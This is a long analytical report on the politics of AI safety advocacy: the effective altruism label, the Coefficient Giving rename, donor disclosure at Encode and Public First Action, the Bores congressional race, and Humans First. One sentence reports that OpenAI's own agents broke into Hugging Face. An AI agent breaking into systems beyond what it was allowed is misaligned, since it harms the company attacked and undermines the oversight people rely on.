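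Reporters adopted the new name but kept linking the organisation to effective altruism. On the first day, Vox wrote that it was "inescapably associated with" the movement. In September 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), a Spanish news agency's guide to the quarrel, still gave both names in its list of the movement's patrons. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* also gave both names and immediately afterwards mentioned Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. In March, Transformer identified the old organisation as one of the movement's flagships.

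Hostile groups adjusted even faster. By June 2026 the conservative Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* was accusing "Coefficient Giving–funded" fellowships of placing people aligned with the movement in Senate offices and federal departments. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* identified the funder as "effective altruist Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic organization", without the old name. InfluenceWatch, a conservative database of non-profits, objected that the announcement had not acknowledged Open Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that Tuna had formed in late 2024. On the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* placed Moskovitz "firmly in the E.A. camp". The renaming therefore failed the first test, because within seven months opponents were making the same accusation under the new name.

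Berger gave a much better answer when Semafor's editor-in-chief asked him directly about the label in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Berger said that it had "a lot of baggage" and had "taken a lot of reputational hits", but that using reason and evidence to help others was still "pretty core" to the organisation's work. He added that many of his staff came from elsewhere, such as a vaccine developer who simply wants better vaccines, and then volunteered that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure."

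An opponent can quote any of that but has nothing hidden to expose. Berger was just as direct about the grants for shrimp welfare. "Being weird is a cost", he said, but philanthropy is the right source of money for causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not win a majority vote. This is a respectable view of what foundations are for, but it is also the riskiest thing he said, because the same reasoning applied to AI rules, which need majorities, would support the accusation that a rich minority is steering policy.

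### "EA-adjacent"

Individuals face a similar choice when asked whether they are effective altruists. The usual answer is "EA-adjacent", which the EA Forum's team parodied in an April Fools' Day post, *It's the EA-Adjacent Forum now*. The post announced a change of name, saying that the team were "not really comfortable" calling themselves effective altruists and knew that many users felt the same.

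The quarrel over Anthropic's remarks to Wired led members of the effective altruism movement to ask why people distance themselves from it. One member blamed FTX, arguing that people expect Sam Bankman-Fried's crimes to count against them and their projects. The member thought this fear was misplaced, because ordinary members could not have prevented the fraud and outsiders do not blame them for it. In the member's view, people imagine that outsiders blame them because the movement was the centre of their own world.

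Another member thought people were mainly afraid of seeming biased. Listeners discount a New York Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series more than the same prediction from someone who merely follows baseball. A researcher who warns about AI likewise has a reason to avoid looking like a member of a team, whatever its reputation.

The timing fits both explanations. One participant recalled that many people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes already declined the name before 2020, so the collapse of FTX cannot have started the habit, but that it had grown stronger since. Someone who joined well after the collapse gave a different reason, which was that outsiders who hear "effective altruist" picture a man in tech who reads long blog posts, while the speaker means a way of choosing charities. Another member admitted that their own motives might include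 status and job prospects as well as strategy.

The practical weakness of "EA-adjacent" as an answer to the label is that it tells listeners there is a connection without saying what it is, so a suspicious listener will look for it. This is worse when people are worried about bias, because a reader who discovers an expert's ties afterwards will probably discount the expert's views more than one who heard about them at the start. Saying "I give through GiveWell, and I disagree with much of the rest" takes hardly longer and leaves less for others to discover later.

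### Elmore's case for leaving

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks that people who keep having to distinguish themselves from other effective altruists should give up the name. She had wanted the movement to welcome anyone who looked for the best way to improve the world and then acted on it. She says that from about 2017 it turned towards recruiting people into a few careers, while a small core came to control the money and the teaching materials, and so to decide what counted as effective. Members outside that core could not change this, but they lent their names to the movement.

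Her main argument is that people who accept the benefits of a community, including grants, also accept a share of the blame. She wrote that people are happy to be one community when it offers friends and funding, but present themselves as unconnected individuals as soon as someone criticises it. When she left to work on PauseAI, she concluded that by staying she had been endorsing things she opposed.

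A member who works on global development replied that he calls himself an effective altruist because he is committed to finding the best way to help others, and that he had never needed to accept everything Elmore described. His answer is reasonable for someone whose work isn't under attack in Washington. Elmore's argument applies more strongly to AI policy groups that depend on the movement's grants, because leaving the movement while keeping the grants would change very little.

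People can also leave effective altruism openly. Another person involved with PauseAI had come to identify less with the movement, partly because the campaign has to include people who do not share the movement's ideas, but still explained the connection and endorsed the principles whenever anyone asked. This is a stronger position than "EA-adjacent" because the distance is real and the speaker discloses the past connection.

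### Losing the ideas with the name

The most serious objection from inside the movement is that people who drop the name may eventually abandon the reasons for the work. The member who raised it accepted that a policy group need not advertise effective altruism. He worried about groups that play down their purpose to win allies, hire people who never knew that purpose, and plan to return to it once they have influence. He compared them to an idealistic politician who compromises for years and eventually forgets what the compromises were for.

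His best example was a reading on AI risks from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. Its summary covered discrimination, copyright, privacy and faulty self-driving cars before the catastrophes that had drawn people like him to the subject. He had met people who finished the course without seeming to know that anyone worried about human extinction. He also pointed to 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of the movement and now concentrates on AI, and to student groups that have become AI safety or "AI security" programmes. These are one critic's observations, and he said his opening scene, a retreat full of unfamiliar newcomers, was fictionalised.

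Another member listed ways the plan could fail. A group may keep gathering influence and never decide the time is right to use it. New recruits may change its culture until the staff who cared most about extinction leave. Or people who once earned respect by working on the gravest risks may find that policy circles respect something else, and change their priorities to match.

Coefficient Giving shows little sign of this. Gertler reported that the same team was doing the same work on AI and other catastrophic risks, and Berger still defends that work with the original reasoning, which rests on a low probability of an enormous outcome. The danger seems greater for groups that change their staff and subject matter along with their name. For advocates of AI rules, though, some of what the critic regretted is ordinary coalition-building, because a senator's vote for a bill counts the same whether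 the senator is worried about privacy, fraud or extinction.

### Defending the name

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism took the opposite course. In November 2026 he told AFP, in the article carried by Khaleej Times, that the scrutiny since the summer was a chance to open up rather than retreat, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He cited attendance at the movement's New York conference in October as evidence of recovery. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, was content for the movement to have no spokesperson even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

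Defending the name also means protecting it from damaging associations. That September Manifund, a charity that funds the movement's causes, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and gone to prison. According to Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, Robinson responded that she "hasn't done the work" to regain the community's trust, and that his organisation would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events. This was a clearer response than the movement gave in 2022. But an opponent could fairly ask how a movement without leaders can exclude someone, even if Robinson was only deciding who may use his own organisation's events.

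Robinson's openness also had limits. The AFP article discussed Anthropic's ties to the movement, but neither his quoted remarks nor the rest of the piece mentioned that he had been one of the trustees overseeing the company in 2025. That fact was public and may not have come up in the interview, but it would have been useful for him to raise it.

Peter Singer also defended the movement by name. In his October 2026 column, he wondered how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 members in which 61 percent said they would put the movement's resources into present suffering and 35 percent into long-term causes, which then included AI safety. In a later AP interview (*Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism*), he called the idea that the movement is all about AI a "complete mischaracterization".

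He was partly right. Forbes India reports that the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's own giving has gone to global health, which also supports Robinson's claim about where the movement's money goes. But the survey is old, and Singer himself wrote that members have become far more worried about AI since then. Robinson told AFP that AI safety "gets the most emphasis right now", which is hard to reconcile with Singer's view that it is not the majority element.

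In January 2026, William MacAskill joked on Yascha Mounk's podcast, in the episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that when he promotes effective altruism he can ask people whether they disagree with the effectiveness or with the altruism. He admitted that the real disputes are about what follows from those two ideas. Mounk had already made the same distinction, calling the movement trivially true in one sense and ambitious and controversial in another. The joke defends only the two basic ideas, so it would not persuade a critic of shrimp welfare or AI rules.

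The White House memo of September 2026 quoted Singer's most disputed ethical opinions, and he complained that these had nothing to do with the movement. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* used his view that newborns lack the same claim to life as self-aware persons, along with a 2015 article in which MacAskill and Amanda Askell argued that killing predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering. Singer could fairly reply that members need not share his views on infants, but that is harder to argue when he is the one defending the movement in the newspapers.

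The open approach did get the movement's ideas a hearing. In a leader that the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist wrote that critics "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". It praised the movement's charity and its record in predicting AI's progress, and dismissed the charge of fanaticism as too crude. It also called the movement dangerous, because people who believe they are calculating for all of humanity may come to trust only themselves with AI. This argument is much better than "shrimp over families" and harder to answer.

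### Openings and policy aims

Elmore gave opponents the least to use against her. She left the movement, explained why, and publicly disagrees with its largest funder, so it is hard to claim that she acts for its donors. Few others can do the same, because most AI safety groups still need the movement's money. Among those who kept their ties, Berger disclosed more in one interview than his organisation did in its announcement, which left opponents less to uncover. Those who openly defended the label hid nothing about their membership, but they had to answer for strange opinions that prominent members had published.

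Publicly defending the movement has a further drawback for AI policy. Robinson and Singer both defend it by saying that AI is only one of its causes. Singer adds that he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised the attention some members give to extinction, though he supports controlling AI and cites an Ipsos poll in which 66 percent of American adults wanted its development slowed. But someone lobbying for a safety bill gains little from hearing that the movement is mostly about malaria, and an opponent can quote Singer against colleagues who do fear extinction.

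Coefficient Giving's new name did not obstruct its policy work, even if it did little for its reputation. In the month it announced the change, it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The following summer OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse how OpenAI's own agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. Berger told Smith that the early grants for AI safety now "look quite prescient", and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Unlike Robinson, he can argue for AI rules without first defending a movement. But his organisation also pays many of the people who argue for those rules, so critics of the money will keep asking whether they speak for themselves or for their funder.

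## Publishing donors or withholding them: Encode, Public First Action and the Bores campaign

Groups that argue for AI rules must also decide how much to tell the public about their funders. Encode, a small advocacy group, names its institutional funders but gives no amounts. Public First Action, which has raised far more, keeps nearly all of its donors' names private. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, mostly talked about who was paying for the attacks on him.

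### What Encode publishes

Encode campaigns for state and federal AI laws and was a formal sponsor of SB 53, the California transparency law. Its website names seven funders: the Archewell, Heising-Simons and We Are Family foundations, America's Promise Alliance, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode also takes donations from ordinary employees of the leading AI companies, who it says "strongly wish to see their own industry regulated", but it refuses money from those companies' executives, from corporations and from foreign governments.

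The list does not include Coefficient Giving, and most of the funders on it have little to do with effective altruism. Archewell belongs to Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, and several others mainly support young people. But Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and most of its grants go to reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute campaigns about the same risk.

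An opponent could therefore cite two names on Encode's donor list to call it an effective altruist front, and a defender could cite the other five. Neither could prove much, because the list would look the same whether Tallinn's fund supplied 5 percent of the budget or 90 percent. The opponent could add that Encode refuses money from AI executives but accepts it from a fund whose patron invested in Anthropic.

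Encode's home page also has a shorter version of the list, which names only the youth fund, Archewell and Heising-Simons, "and others". The "others" include the two funders most concerned with extinction. The short version is probably there to save space, since the full list is on the same page, but hostile researchers collect details like this.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes much more about its donors. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with its date, and says what some of them were for. Its grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, including a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $451,000 the same month. Critics can readily see from the list that Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient Giving and use that against it, but they can't claim to have discovered it.

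### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to ask Encode about its funding. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two in August 2025, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. According to The Decoder, a sheriff delivered Calvin's to his home. The subpoenas became public in October, when Calvin described the episode on X.

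Other groups had received them too. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven non-profit recipients that had criticised the company. One was the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) recounts that Johnston learned from his roommate that a man was at the door with legal papers.

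Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. Encode, which was not a party to the case, had filed an amicus brief supporting Musk's claim, and other groups had publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that this "raised transparency questions about who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". These are the second and third of the four charges that come with the "effective altruist" label, though Kwon did not use the label in that statement.

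Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that OpenAI asked the seven groups for their communications about Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode for communications about SB 53, a state transparency bill. Calvin said the demand covered his exchanges with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask who is behind an outsider that takes its opponent's side, but SB 53 had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, and asking about it made the company's explanation harder to believe.

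Calvin answered that OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". The San Francisco Standard, cited by Gizmodo, reported that the documents linking Encode to Musk and Meta did not exist. Encode could answer OpenAI's accusation with a denial because it was specific and, by Encode's account, false. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, added that much of the AI safety community was critical of Musk's AI company, xAI.

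The exchange went well for Encode. Reporters wrote about OpenAI's conduct, and Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", saying he was possibly risking his whole career by posting it. Coverage largely dropped the question of who funds Encode. Its website lists foundations that support it, but the list doesn't show who gives to those foundations.

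After the subpoenas, many of the non-profit leaders Zeff approached would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups. Those reports also gave donors who read them a new reason to stay off any published donor list.

### Where Public First Action's money comes from

The advocates' largest political operation began as a response to a super PAC funded by their opponents. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched that super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in backing. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name their donors. Leading the Future says it favours a single national framework for AI and opposes state laws such as New York's.

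Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, then set up Public First to counter it. Their main organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), so it can keep its donors private, and it does. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), it has ties to three super PACs: Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Public First PAC supports both. Having leaders from both parties, neither of whom came to politics through effective altruism, makes it harder to dismiss the group as a Democratic or an effective altruist project.

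Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced a second $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts are for public education and policy work and that the group cannot use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor.

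Transformer reported in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had by then passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs for election advertising. Because Anthropic's money was barred from elections, Transformer concluded that all of this had come from other donors, and nobody outside the group knew who they were. The super PACs complied with the law by naming Public First Action as the giver, but the non-profit did not have to name its own donors.

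Six people had also given to the super PACs directly, and their names were public. Among them were two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave the largest of the six gifts, $500,000. Transformer noted that others had links to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei later gave $1 million under his own name.

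The restriction on Anthropic's gifts does less to limit election spending than it seems to. Suppose a group has $30 million and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can pay for the same education programme with that gift and spend all of its original $30 million on elections. Its election budget triples, though none of the company's money pays for campaign advertisements. The law limits this somewhat, because a 501(c)(4) may do only some election work, and in this example elections grow from a third of the group's spending to 60 percent. There is no public evidence that Public First Action shifted its money this way, but the restriction doesn't prevent it, and checking would require the group's full accounts.

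### The charge of inconsistency

Transformer thought it ironic that a group campaigning for openness at AI companies hid its own donors. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues, and the people who gave to its super PACs come from communities that value candour. Leading the Future, by contrast, disclosed all of its super PAC's donors.

Public First Action declined to comment on its donors as a matter of general policy. Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard", and that he had given to the super PAC to counteract the AI industry's political spending. The practice is common. OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, counted more than $1 billion in such spending in 2024, its director of insights told the Los Angeles Times. But the charge was inconsistency, and pointing to the many other groups that do the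 same doesn't answer it, because most of them do not campaign for transparency.

Transformer itself offered a better defence. Rules for frontier models are meant to let the public judge whether a dangerous technology is safe, while campaign finance rules are meant to prevent corruption, and a group may care about one without taking on the other. Transformer then made the fair reply that in both cases disclosure lets outsiders check what an organisation is doing.

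Some donors also have a practical reason for secrecy that neither Cohen nor the group gave in the article. Carson has said that his donors include employees of OpenAI and other rival AI companies. Someone who works at OpenAI and pays for campaigns against candidates its president supports could fear for their job, and OpenAI had already subpoenaed its critics. But foundations and charities have less to fear from being named than employees do, and Carson also told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2026), that the group had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave its first $20 million.

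Carson's secrecy about donors weakened his rebuttal of the suggestion that his group was Anthropic's tool. On his figures, Anthropic had supplied $20 million of the first $50 million, or 40 percent, but he did not name the donors of the other $30 million, so reporters had only his word. By the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million, which would lower Anthropic's share to 25 percent if it had given nothing more. Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a project that tracks political money, describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI developers and investors who together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profits that hide their donors.

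If most of the $30 million came from organisations that also fund effective altruism, publishing the donors' names would have replaced the accusation of secrecy with one of effective altruist backing. Carson seemed partly prepared for that. He told the Associated Press that the contest was not between two billionaires but between "two philosophical movements fighting it out", and that "all of them have wealthy supporters". This was more candid than most of the denials from Anthropic's leaders, although he did not name the movement on his own side.

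### Bores and the names of his attackers

Bores had worked as a data scientist at Palantir before winning a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. There he sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the biggest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat, the super PAC Leading the Future made him its first target. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, an article for The Nation, Bores recalls getting a call about this on 16 November 2025. Three weeks later, the group threatened to spend at least $10 million against him.

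The early advertisements attacked Bores's work for Palantir and suggested he was a hypocrite for opposing the immigration agency that used its software. Bores replied that he had left the company because of its contract with the agency. He sent a cease-and-desist letter over one advertisement, but the super PAC's affiliate, Think Big, kept running it and had spent $326,000 on it by January, City & State (2026) reported. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, who was helping to pay for the attack, had co-founded Palantir.

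Effective altruism came into the campaign through Sam Bankman-Fried. Grigera Naón (2026), writing for a cryptocurrency news site, reported in March that industry groups were tying Bores to Bankman-Fried's donors. A Think Big mailer told voters that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress", according to a report republished by MEXC. The claim was based on about $100,000 that a Bankman-Fried super PAC spent supporting Bores's Assembly campaign in 2022, before the fraud at FTX became public. A television advertisement also used this spending against Bores, asking, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

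In May Leading the Future itself used the label when its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Nguyen (2026), in *AI tried to bury this politician*, that Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic and its investors, by "the Effective Altruist community" and by fringe groups funded by dark money (political money from undisclosed sources). The accusation that Bores had been bought was abuse, but he did have some of the support Vlasto described. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million. Members of the movement were publicly urging one another to donate to Bores, and the post *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* recommended him because he would champion safety laws focused on catastrophic and existential risk.

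Bores answered by naming his opponents' donors. He told PoliticsNY's *Campaign Insiders* (2026) that "three of Trump's largest donors" had set up the group spending $10 million to beat him. In The Nation he listed Andreessen's firm, Brockman, Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity, and called their spending "a credential". The Associated Press also described Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Lonsdale as major Trump donors, a useful fact for him in a heavily Democratic district. He could name the donors because Leading the Future, as a super PAC, had to disclose them.

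Bores was much less specific about the money spent to support him. He told the Associated Press that everyone who supported AI regulation, "from teachers to tech workers", had united on his side, and that the race was "one ideology versus another". Neither that statement nor the Nation article mentions Bankman-Fried or effective altruism. The article ends by calling organised people the only answer to organised money, but Bores was benefiting from organised money too. By June, when both networks had spent more than $7.5 million on the race, a separate super PAC, Dream NYC, had spent $1.7 million supporting him. Its two largest backers were AI safety specialists at Anthropic and OpenAI.

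Bores could not legally direct these groups or coordinate with them, and he had no say in whether Public First Action published its donors. But he could have said that some of his supporters came from effective altruism and that he welcomed their votes and money on the same terms as everyone else's. Because he left this out, his answer looks evasive next to his precision about the other side.

Voters in Manhattan may not have cared. Other candidates did take up Vlasto's accusation, but only the part about Anthropic. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". That attack was easier to explain than one about a philosophical movement, and Carson's secrecy had made it harder to answer.

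### The June primary

Bores lost on 23 June. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that, with 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent and Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, had 39.1 percent. Schlossberg came a distant third. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

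Leading the Future had little reason to celebrate the result, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, on the night he won, told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his side would win either way. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Encode's Calvin, an ally of Bores who had worked for the same law, argued that the attacks had lifted Bores from single figures in the polls to within a few thousand votes of a seat. The Bores campaign also said that its own polling showed voters warming to him after hearing negative information about him, but campaigns release the polls that suit them.

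It is hard to credit the counterattack alone, because outside groups also spent heavily in support of Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total at $19 million for him and $8 million against. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks alone, and spending by other groups, such as Dream NYC, probably explains the difference. HR NEWS divides Sledge's figure into roughly $13.2 million for Bores and $8.2 million against. By either count, Bores campaigned against AI billionaires while outside AI money favored him by a wide margin. Naming his attackers probably helped make him known, as did advertisements paid for by supporters he did not name.

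Later in the year AI money itself became unpopular. In October 2026 Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants strong AI regulation, and the polling firm Data for Progress published a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives, Common Dreams reported. Around 85 percent were concerned about such spending, while roughly 72 percent were concerned about spending by AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

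Guardrails Action wanted this result, and people who tell a pollster that a donor would put them off may still vote for their party. AI was also a low priority for most voters, ranking 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites. Still, both sides behaved as though the money had become a liability. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

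The poll is also awkward for the safety side, because its question covered super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives, and Dario Amodei's $1 million puts Public First in that category. A Democrat who boasted of being attacked by another AI network would have to explain any support from Public First.

### What a name gives an opponent

Disclosing its donors hurt Leading the Future. Demand Progress, a left-wing advocacy group, built a website, AI Money Watch, that uses federal election filings to show which races the super PAC has spent money on and which candidates it has endorsed. Common Dreams used the tracker to point out that the super PAC's three biggest beneficiaries were Democrats, including Ritchie Torres of the Bronx. According to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, Brockman eventually told colleagues that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" and that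 he and his wife, who had given it $25 million, did not plan to give more. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded that "the pressure is working".

Nobody could have put the same pressure on Public First Action's unnamed donors, so concealment works if the aim is to keep money coming in. But it also let opponents use the phrase "dark money", as Vlasto did in May, and attribute the whole network to the one donor they knew about, which also had the most to gain from AI rules.

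Vlasto also named effective altruists without a donor list, so withholding it did not protect Bores from the label. Publishing it might have given his opponents more names to connect, much as the Stanford Review used political donations to link people when it attacked the calls for a slowdown in AI. But donation amounts can help a group rebut a charge when names alone cannot. If Carson had published a list showing that the movement's donors had given, say, a fifth of the total, a reporter who wanted to call the group an effective altruist front would have had to account for the other four-fifths. If they had given most of the money, he would have been better off saying so before a reporter did.

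Leading the Future also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, that does not name its donors. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, Build American AI commissioned a campaign offering social media personalities $5,000 a video to warn about Chinese AI. OpenAI says it does not fund either organisation and that Brockman gives in a personal capacity. Obsolete reports that hardly anyone outside the company believes the organisations are separate from it, and that Build American AI's director referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist. Amodei's gift to Public First raises the same difficulty for Anthropic, which says its own money stays out of elections. Advocates have a weak case against the other side's undisclosed donors while their own are undisclosed too.

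### More donors, and more places to give

A group whose main funder is unpopular can try to find others. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology alongside Coefficient Giving. These funders are less varied than they look, because Coefficient Giving has been a large funder of the Georgetown centre and Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

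A newer source of money is Humanity AI, an alliance of foundations outside the effective altruist movement. It has committed $500 million, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors will administer, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists Mellon, Ford, Doris Duke, Mozilla and Omidyar Network among the members. Encode does not currently name any of these five as a funder. Advocates funded by these foundations would be much harder to call effective altruists.

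Members, however, must make grants for democracy, education, artists, work or personal security. Extinction is not on that list, so a safety group that wanted a grant would have to work on something else or describe its work differently. People in the movement who fear that safety groups will drift from their purpose would see this as an example of that drift.

In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that stock market listings will soon make many employees of the leading AI companies very rich. Many of these employees care deeply about AI safety, Leicht argues, but they will find only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington able to use their money. They may give these organisations more than they can spend well, which would alarm opponents and draw a forceful response, or they may give nothing. The problem reinforces itself because the groups that receive money first build the reputations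 and contacts that attract the next donors.

Leicht's example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have written the strongest state rules on frontier models into federal law in exchange for preempting, or overriding, many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with links to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks the group was entitled to make that bet but regrets that nobody on the safety side had the money to make the opposite one. He admits he liked the bill, which may be why he sees its failure as a sign of narrow funding. It could equally be a sign that most advocates thought the bill was a bad bargain.

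He recommends a portfolio of organisations with different tactics, able to reach both parties and the likely presidential candidates of 2028. This would help against the charge that a small network coordinates everything, which an opponent would struggle to argue if two safety groups publicly fought over a bill. It would help much less against the charge of hidden money, because groups that disagree can still get their funding from the same few hundred AI employees.

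The new wealth will also strain Encode's rule on donors, which bars executives of the leading companies but allows donations from their ordinary employees. That made sense when executives were the rich ones. After a company goes public, a long-serving engineer may be able to give more than many foundations, and may own enough shares to profit if a law favours the company. Encode could keep the rule and also publish donation amounts, as Epoch does, so that readers can see when a large part of its budget comes from one employee or one company's employees.

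## Outsiders in front: Humans First and Irreplaceable

Most people judge a campaign by who speaks for it, not by who funds it. Public First Action chose two former members of Congress as its leaders. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit behind the 2023 letter on the risk of extinction, looked much further outside its own circle in 2026. Its staff set up Humans First, which soon became a campaign for conservatives. Irreplaceable, which recruits students and the left, also seems to have started at the Center.

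Safety advocates had good reason to want new people. In March 2026, activists rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Stop the AI Race. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign, referring to the chips that run AI, read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". Concern about AI was far more common than the crowd suggests. In a 2025 Pew poll, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

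### How Humans First began

The idea was partly Joe Allen's. Allen, a former concert rigger, covered technology for *War Room*, the show of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. He objects mainly to transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond the limits of human nature, because he thinks it sets human invention above God's creation. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First", according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He has never believed that AI will ruin everyone and thinks the people he calls "doomers" exaggerate, but he found their warnings strong enough to build a social movement on. He says he began discussing such a movement that summer with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety.

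In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organisation in California with start-up money lent by the Center. People at the Center also asked around for someone to lead a conservative wing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a former organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, recommended Amy Kremer. She had run Tea Party bus tours and founded several groups supporting Trump. She also helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing.

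The group launched in March as a nonpartisan movement, and its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from big AI companies and their investors. On the evening of 17 March it drew about 75 people to a church hall in Manhattan. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes an audience of MAGA conservatives, environmentalists, worried AI engineers and neighbours who wanted to know whether data centres would raise their electricity bills. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, attacked the group on X.

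### Schachtel's claim and the replies

Sacks was sharing an essay by Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer who publishes The Dossier, and repeated its description of the group as "a censorship power play". The post got more than 21 million views on X, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling" the next morning.

In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel argues that conservatives distrust whatever effective altruism proposes because its donors are rich progressives from the Bay Area, so the movement needed "a vehicle that didn't look like it came from them". He says employees of the Center for AI Safety built that vehicle without advertising their day jobs, hired or courted well-known conservatives, and used them to sell a plan for controlling what AI systems may say. He calls this astroturf, a campaign that looks grassroots but is organised and paid for from above.

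Schachtel also has an interest in the dispute. Transformer identifies him as a policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, and the Innovation Council campaigns for Trump's AI plan. This is a reason to check his claims, many of which are correct.

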